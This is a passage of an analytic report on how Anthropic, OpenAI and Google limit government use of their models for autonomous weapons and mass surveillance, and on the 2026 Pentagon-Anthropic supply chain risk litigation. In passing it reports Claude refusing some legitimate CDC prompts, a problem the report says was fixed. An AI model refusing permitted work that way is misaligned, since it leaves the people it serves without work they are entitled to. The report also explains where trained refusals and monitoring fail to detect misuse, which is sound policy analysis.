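| Meta's exception for US agencies | Probably | It waives the ban on military use |
| "Lawful operational use" alone (xAI, Microsoft, Amazon) | Yes, if the attack is lawful | Unpublished terms could still forbid it |

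The munition fits the wording of OpenAI's principles almost exactly. They require a person to decide on the type of target, the duration and the area, and the commander has decided all three. Approval isn't automatic, because OpenAI would still give the project "heightened scrutiny", and reviewers would consider how close the model is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it. A reviewer who wanted to reject the munition could argue that the commander didn't know enough about its error rate to make an informed decision. But the lack of a human decision on each strike would not be enough to reject it.

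Someone who read only OpenAI's February summary of its red line would expect the opposite, that the company would refuse. OpenAI could reconcile the two positions by saying that the Pentagon agreement bans a use the company's general principles allow, but the published clause doesn't clearly ban that use either.

Anthropic would very probably refuse to let Claude control the munition, because choosing vehicles to destroy without human approval seems to be the central example of what it refused. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that a weapon under so many limits is only partly autonomous, and Amodei accepts partly autonomous weapons. To agree on a definition, the two sides would have to settle whether a commander's decision before launch counts as human involvement in the attack.

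Small changes to the case alter the moral question more than they alter the answers in the table. To use invented numbers, suppose the munitions examine 500 civilian vehicles in the two hours and the model mistakes one in 2,000 for a launcher. The expected number of mistakes is 0.25. If the square grows to 100 kilometers on each side and the time to 48 hours, the area is 100 times larger and the mission 24 times longer. With enough munitions, the system might then examine 1.2 million civilian vehicles and mistake 600 for launchers.

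In both cases the commander has set a target type, an area and a time limit. OpenAI's principles set no maximum for any of them. Its reviewers could and should refuse the larger mission, because no commander could supervise it effectively. But the written conditions fit both missions, so a refusal would depend on the reviewers' judgment of the particular project.

The target type matters just as much. Rocket launchers look fairly distinctive, and civilians don't use them. "Armed men" is also a type of target, but if the commander's order named it, the model would have to tell soldiers from police officers, farmers with rifles and fighters trying to surrender. The law of armed conflict would forbid many of the resulting attacks, and OpenAI says it won't support uses that facilitate war crimes. Neither rule helps much unless someone can predict the model's mistakes before launch.

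### Who counts as domestic

All the surviving limits on surveillance in the government agreements protect people at home better than people abroad, but they differ on who belongs to the protected group. The table below covers hypothetical cases in which the US government deliberately watches people in bulk.

| Person under surveillance | Anthropic's ban for the Pentagon | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | OpenAI's July principles | Google's agreement, as reported |
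|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | Protected | Protected | Protected, unless authorized and constrained | Protected, unless human oversight is "appropriate" |
| Permanent resident in Ohio | Depends on who is an "American" | Probably protected | Same as a citizen | Probably the same as a citizen |
| Foreign student in Ohio | Depends on who is an "American" | Probably not protected | Same as a citizen | Probably the same as a citizen |
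| US citizen in Berlin | Protected | Probably protected | Unclear | Unclear |
| German citizen in Berlin | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The scope of the surveillance ban in OpenAI's agreement depends on the term "U.S. persons", which the published excerpts don't define. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the agreement cites, the term covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, and certain companies and associations. If the agreement uses that meaning, the ban does not cover a student on a visa, a temporary worker or someone in the country illegally. Adding "nationals" extends the ban to very few other people, such as American Samoans who are US nationals but not citizens.

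These people still have some legal protection, because the Fourth Amendment covers more than citizens and the agreement requires compliance with it. But the promise not to monitor people with purchased data refers only to "U.S. persons or nationals". This wording seems to omit the residents who would most interest a government looking for immigrants to deport. The agreement also forbids using the system for domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it, which is weak protection wherever the law does.

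The July principles solve this problem. They define domestic surveillance as surveillance by a government of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction", which clearly includes the student in Ohio. They therefore cover non-citizens better than the contract does, though they are worse on purchased data. Anthropic's court declaration refers to "Americans", its emails to "U.S. persons" and its public statements to domestic surveillance. These terms cover overlapping but different groups. The last includes the student, but the first two probably don't.

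Foreigners abroad, such as a German in Berlin, have the least protection under every text. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon expressly permits analysis of foreign intelligence, and OpenAI's agreement requires only that intelligence work on private information follow US law and have "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". Watching a whole foreign city could meet that test if officials were looking for spies or terrorists there.

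One of OpenAI's other principles gives foreigners some protection. It opposes automated decisions that directly affect "an identifiable person's" liberty or safety, wherever the person lives. A model could not decide by itself to detain the German, but it could help an analyst study the movements of everyone in Berlin, and the analyst could then make that decision.

The domestic limit is harder to defend now that OpenAI is expanding its work with several governments. Its partners in cyber defense include Germany, France, Canada and Australia. Nothing suggests that these partnerships involve mass surveillance, but the United States could watch Germans while Germany watched Americans, and the two could exchange the results without either spying on its own population. OpenAI's principle against evading legal obligations and oversight would forbid the exchange if its purpose was to get around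 domestic law, but the principle would be harder to apply if each government had a genuine foreign intelligence reason for its program.

A developer could ban mass surveillance everywhere but allow surveillance of armed forces, spies and terrorist groups. It could then support foreign intelligence while refusing to help watch an entire friendly population. None of the three companies has published such a limit for its government work.

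### Authorized, constrained and intentional

A program fails the "unauthorized or unconstrained" test only if it lacks permission or limits. OpenAI does not specify who has to give permission, so it could be Congress, a judge, the president or an agency's own lawyer.

A secret court approved the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records for much of the program's life, and rules restricted how analysts could search the records, so the program was authorized and constrained in the ordinary sense. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied on did not authorize the program. A company that applied OpenAI's test in 2010 would probably have supported the analysis, then learned five years later that it should have refused.

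The principles can also be read more strictly, because OpenAI wants oversight to be effective and says some legal frameworks may have to change before deployment is appropriate. A cautious reviewer could therefore decide that secret approval is not enough, though the principles don't require that decision.

The word "intentionally" creates a different loophole in the Pentagon agreement. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that the government has long described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental. If a model summarizes everything an agency collected from targets overseas, it may process thousands of Americans' messages even though no one targeted those Americans. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight agreements allow this kind of "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

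Later searches of the collected messages matter more. If an analyst asks the model to find every message from a particular woman in Ohio, that looks like deliberate monitoring, and the March language should forbid it. The government could argue that it collected the messages lawfully and is only searching its own files. The clause's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", give this argument some support because they may mean that the ban extends only as far as the law does. EFF makes the same objection. OpenAI evidently reads the words as adding legal protection to a separate ban. Both readings are reasonable, and this ambiguity is a serious flaw in a clause that OpenAI describes as making its principles "as clear as possible".

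Anthropic's surveillance ban covers only "mass" surveillance, which includes watching a whole country but not a single suspect, and it sets no threshold between the two. A program that profiles the 3,000 people who attended a protest may or may not be banned. OpenAI's March language handles this case better because it doesn't depend on numbers, and so do its July principles if the government is retaliating against the protesters. Anthropic's ban is better for a program with full legal approval, since it has no exception for lawful or authorized surveillance.

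### Targeting support and other uses outside the limits

Most military uses of a language model involve neither autonomous weapons nor mass domestic surveillance. None of the known government terms bans a model from sorting reports, ranking possible targets or recommending which to attack, as long as a person makes the decision. OpenAI says it does not categorically disallow "targeting-related uses". Anthropic's general policy bans targeting software, but its two limits for the Pentagon don't. Google's reported clause mentions target selection only when it is done without appropriate human oversight.

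The companies have a reason to allow AI to support targeting. A flat ban would also forbid uses that could save lives, such as flagging a school beside a proposed target. OpenAI argues that AI may help people use force with greater precision.

But a person's approval can mean very little. Suppose a model proposes 600 targets in a day and two officers split them, each working a 12-hour shift. Each officer has 2.4 minutes per target with no breaks. If the model has left out a report that mentions a school, the officer is unlikely to find it in that time. OpenAI's demand for meaningful judgment applies here, and its reviewers might insist on fewer targets or more staff. The published Pentagon clauses don't require meaningful judgment, and neither do Anthropic's bans, as far as the court record describes them.

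The limits also leave room for offensive cyber operations. OpenAI's principles explicitly draw no distinction between offense and defense, because the same capability can serve both. This is a fair point about software that finds security flaws, but it also means that a model may help attack another country's computers if the operation is lawful and people remain responsible for it. Most of the limits also don't cover planning a munition's mission. A model could recommend the area, time period and target type, and the commander could accept all three unchanged. OpenAI's principles would still require an informed human decision, but OpenAI's weapons clause covers only directing the weapon.

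### Agreement on the words

All three companies would object to a weapon that roamed without limits and killed anyone it selected, and to a secret program that used a model to profile every American for no lawful purpose. The Pentagon says it wants neither. The companies differ on harder cases, even though they use the same terms.

The clearest disagreement is about the human role in an attack. Anthropic's position appears to require a person to decide on the strikes, at least until models become reliable. Under OpenAI's principles, a person can set the conditions and leave individual strikes to the machine. The Pentagon's phrase about human judgment and Google's "appropriate human oversight" are both vague enough to fit either position. All of them can therefore condemn autonomous weapons "without human involvement" and still disagree about whether a munition may carry out individual strikes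 under conditions a person has set.

The companies also disagree about whether mass surveillance can be acceptable, though their wording obscures this. Google's reported clause seems to allow it with human oversight, and under OpenAI's principles it can be acceptable if it is authorized and constrained. Anthropic considers mass surveillance of Americans wrong even when it is legal. Human review may reduce errors, but it doesn't address people's objection to the government having profiles of them at all.

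Anthropic's stronger wording does not fully explain why it lost its contract. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft, "I think we are very close here", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. If he meant it, the two sides had nearly agreed on wording, though they might still have disagreed about what it allowed. EFF cites reports that the Pentagon had at one point offered to respect Anthropic's red lines only "as appropriate", which would have kept Anthropic's wording but let officials decide when to follow it.

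## Can a developer hold its limits against a government customer?

To enforce a limit in a government contract, a developer must be able to detect violations and respond to them. Anthropic could do neither once the Pentagon was running Claude on classified networks. In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon a "purely contractual limit", because the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

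Anthropic could still refuse to sign a new contract, and did so in February 2026. The government's response led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

### How a developer can enforce a limit

| Means | On the developer's own commercial service | On the Pentagon's classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The developer can detect a breach and cut off the customer | The developer may never learn of a breach |
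| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | The same, but the Pentagon tests each model first and can reject it |
| Monitoring | Filters flag or block requests, and staff can investigate | Claude Gov, the national security version, records risk scores that Anthropic can't see |
| Withdrawal | The developer can suspend an account at once | The developer can't switch off an installed model but can withhold the next one |

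Contract terms are weaker than they look, partly because the Pentagon used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and those companies had agreed to the usage policy. If an intelligence unit had broken the ban on mass surveillance, Anthropic might have had to complain to a business partner that knew as little about it as Anthropic did. A developer with a direct contract is only slightly better off. A company that sues the US government for breach of contract can usually win only money, and secrecy may prevent even that. In a 2011 ruling on a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets make it impossible to try part of a contract dispute, courts leave both sides as they were before the suit.

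Only trained refusals still work when the developer can't see what the customer is doing. According to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that heard the second lawsuit, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom.

Training a model to enforce a developer's limits works best for requests that look dangerous whoever sends them, such as a request for a nerve gas recipe. Mass surveillance is much harder for a model to detect. If an analyst's software asks Claude where the owner of one phone probably lives, nothing in the request shows whether the agency is investigating one suspected spy or profiling a city of 400,000 people. A request to label the vehicles in a video could come from a traffic study or from a weapon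 about to fire. A developer could train its model to refuse all such requests, but the model would then refuse a lot of legitimate work.

Monitoring could fill this gap, because someone who sees 400,000 similar requests can tell what they add up to. OpenAI reportedly secured cloud-only deployment and a place for its own cleared engineers inside the Pentagon, which should let it notice more than Anthropic could. But those engineers can't tell the public what they see, and probably can't tell most of their colleagues.

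Withdrawal works slowly because the military keeps the model it has already installed. Anthropic can't update an installed Claude model as a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which the Pentagon then tests and decides whether to install. If a developer stops supplying new models, the military is left with an aging one, and the developer's leverage grows as that model falls behind. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to this pace of change at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, observing that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

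This put Anthropic in an awkward position in court, because it had to show that it was no danger to the military by proving how little it could do to enforce its own limits.

### From the first demand to the blacklisting

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth made the same demand of every AI vendor.

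American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 had meanwhile damaged trust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company submitted to the court media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, later wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

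Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei told the Pentagon before the government acted that Anthropic did not object to the use in question, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. A commander might still be uneasy about a supplier that asks such questions during a war, but the supplier can't find out whether its limits are being respected if it isn't allowed to ask.

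Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that it was insecure. At the end of the meeting, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

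At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

Agencies that had no part in the quarrel obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders within days.

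The Pentagon wrote its justification only afterward. Michael completed a four-page memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were very close to a deal.

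### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth acted against Anthropic under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky technology suppliers. According to Lawfare, the only earlier publicly reported use of either law was in September 2025.

The older law, Section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems through the global supply chain. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it.

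The newer one, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It repeats much of this wording but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and to someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. It also sends all challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in California and one in Washington.

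Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The final rulings came a month apart.

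| Issue | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Government actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Did Anthropic pose a supply chain risk? | No. The law concerns covert sabotage, and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms | Yes. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do, and its motive is irrelevant |
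| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No. The government had shown no urgency that excused it from giving notice first | Yes. The need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic afterward |
| Did the Pentagon have to try milder measures? | Yes, and nothing showed that it had considered any | It could make "a clean break" without checking every use of Claude |
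| Result | Set aside | Upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found serious faults in how the Pentagon reached its decision. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The explanation also changed. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it had no access to installed models, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions.

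Anthropic didn't win on every claim in California. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, finding that the company had offered little support for it.

In Washington, Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but the judges reasoned that it could still change Claude's behavior by training different principles into each new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use AI "trapped in amber", without updates.

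The two courts drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Lin saw Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a problem that Anthropic had promptly fixed. The D.C. Circuit thought such refusals showed that Anthropic's restrictions could stop government work. Lin considered the questions about the Venezuelan operation harmless, but the D.C. Circuit thought they had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Both readings are fair up to a point. The incidents show that a restriction can cause trouble by accident, but they provide no evidence that Anthropic planned to cause any.

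### Can both rulings be right?

Both rulings can legally stand because the courts reviewed different actions under different definitions. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law.

Their accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same memo. Lin had more evidence of hostility because she was also reviewing the two social media posts, in which Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". But it would be odd if Hegseth had signed one designation to punish criticism and the other for purely contractual reasons.

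Anthropic's refusal was probably necessary for the punishment, while its public criticism helps explain why the punishment extended to agencies that do no military work. On February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted his terms, which suggests that the contract was the main issue. But news reports about the dispute had already annoyed both sides by then, and Michael's memo cites the company's conduct in the press. The government also acknowledged in a filing that it would still have worried about altered models whatever its contractual rights were.

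Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She argued that the word "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so the law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

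Henderson's interpretation seems better suited to a law about security threats, though the majority has a reasonable answer. Congress had the 2010 law as a model and replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", so it presumably wanted the new law to cover more. But the majority's reading covers too much. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to decline some requests, so each shapes what its product will do and could in principle deny the military a function. If they all fit the definition, it no longer distinguishes dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones. The remaining safeguards are the findings that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't available, and the majority reviewed those leniently.

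### What the Pentagon may do now

Under the September ruling, the Pentagon may refuse to buy from Anthropic, remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for the department. The Pentagon didn't need a designation to switch vendors or end its own contracts with Anthropic. The designation adds the power to restrict contractors and gives Anthropic a damaging label.

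The Pentagon is not allowed to enforce Hegseth's broader ban, under which a company that sells aircraft engines to the Air Force would have had to stop using Claude in its accounting department. The government conceded in Lin's court that no statute allowed this. Lin also found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction to stop agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department from carrying out Trump's February 27 order again. The agencies can still drop Claude for ordinary reasons. Trump's June 5 memorandum gives them another basis for ending contracts with companies that restrict government use, and Lin's ruling did not address it.

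On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

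The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, the designation will remain in force unless the judges suspend or overturn it.

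Lin's ruling in California may not be final either. On April 2, the government appealed the temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Winning it would no longer be enough, because a permanent order normally replaces a temporary one. To overturn the August ruling, the government has to appeal that ruling itself. WIRED expected years of appeals in both cases, according to Bot Mutiny.

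### What other developers can learn from the dispute

Anthropic never agreed to drop its limits. It lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, while OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted lawful-use terms and took over the work. An executive at a rival company who looks only at this outcome will conclude that it is safer to accept such terms.

If a designation would cost a company $2 billion and a defense contract brings in $100 million a year (figures close to Anthropic's), a 5% chance of designation has an expected cost equal to a year's revenue from the contract.

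That calculation doesn't always favor accepting the Pentagon's terms. A developer with firm limits could also stay out of defense work, because a quarrel like Anthropic's starts when a customer already depends on the product. The government would then have fewer suppliers. Anyone who believes democracies need their best AI companies to work on defense should see this as a serious drawback of the designation.

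Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The threat of designation may be strongest after a developer has won government work, because by then it has staff, clearances and customers to lose.

The Pentagon hasn't treated every limit this way. OpenAI negotiated restrictions on the same two subjects as Anthropic and says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms. That discretion arguably gives OpenAI more power to change how a model behaves than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. A developer may therefore be able to keep some limits if it accepts the lawful-use clause, negotiates the exceptions privately and avoids a public fight. But those limits depend on officials' goodwill, and voters may never find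 out what they are.

The September ruling also discourages developers from training restrictions into their models. The majority treated such restrictions as evidence of risk, so a cautious company might remove them and rely on a written ban, which the customer can more easily ignore. And because motive doesn't matter under the majority's reading, a developer gains little legal protection by being open about its restrictions. The military should want developers to be open, since it can plan around a restriction it knows about.

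Developers would have more leverage if they all insisted on the same limits, since the Pentagon could hardly exclude every supplier. But competitors that agreed on such limits among themselves might break antitrust law, and each would be tempted to take the contracts the others gave up.

### Putting the limits into law

A statute would solve much of the enforcement problem. It would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including Llama or a model it had trained itself. Officials couldn't escape a limit by changing suppliers, and no developer would lose business by being the only one to refuse. Cleared congressional staff and the Pentagon's inspector general could check classified uses that a developer never sees. Companies that had signed lawful-use clauses wouldn't need to renegotiate, because the banned uses would no longer be lawful.

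So far, Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense law for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The law for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June. Under these rules, Congress should at least learn what changes, but the rules don't stop the Pentagon from building or using any weapon.

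Attempts to go further made limited progress in 2026. Axios reported in the spring that Congress had stalled on military AI. A Senate panel later approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today, but they have no legal force unless both houses pass them and the president signs them or Congress overrides a veto.

The annual defense authorization bill is the most promising route because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. In January 2021, Congress overrode Trump's veto of that year's bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the latest version in early December 2026. The new Congress that meets in January, with Hakeem Jeffries expected to lead the House, may be more willing to restrict Hegseth. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

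Congress may find it easier to legislate on purchased data than on weapons. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, with support from both parties, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. A similar law would prevent much of the surveillance that worries Amodei, and it wouldn't need to define "mass surveillance".

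If Congress simply copied the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's directive into a statute, the phrase would be harder to repeal but just as vague. A useful law on autonomous weapons would have to settle whether a commander may choose a type of target and an area and leave the individual strikes to a machine. Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits differ on this question.

International rules are further away. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general asked for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a nonbinding resolution supporting further talks, with Russia among those against.

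The Geneva group was due to report to a review conference of the convention's members in November 2026. Even if governments opened formal negotiations soon, they would probably need years to finish and ratify a treaty. The United States has not supported a ban, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it. The talks also concern weapons, so they would not restrict domestic surveillance.

The most recent and vaguest diplomatic step came after Trump met President Xi Jinping of China in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower but firmer understanding that humans should keep control over the decision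 to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

An unwritten understanding may still be useful if it leads to negotiations, and China has less reason to fear American autonomous weapons if it believes that Washington wants limits too. But Bessent's word "involved" could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who launches a swarm and then stops supervising it. A developer also can't cite the understanding in a contract dispute, because there is no text for a judge to apply.
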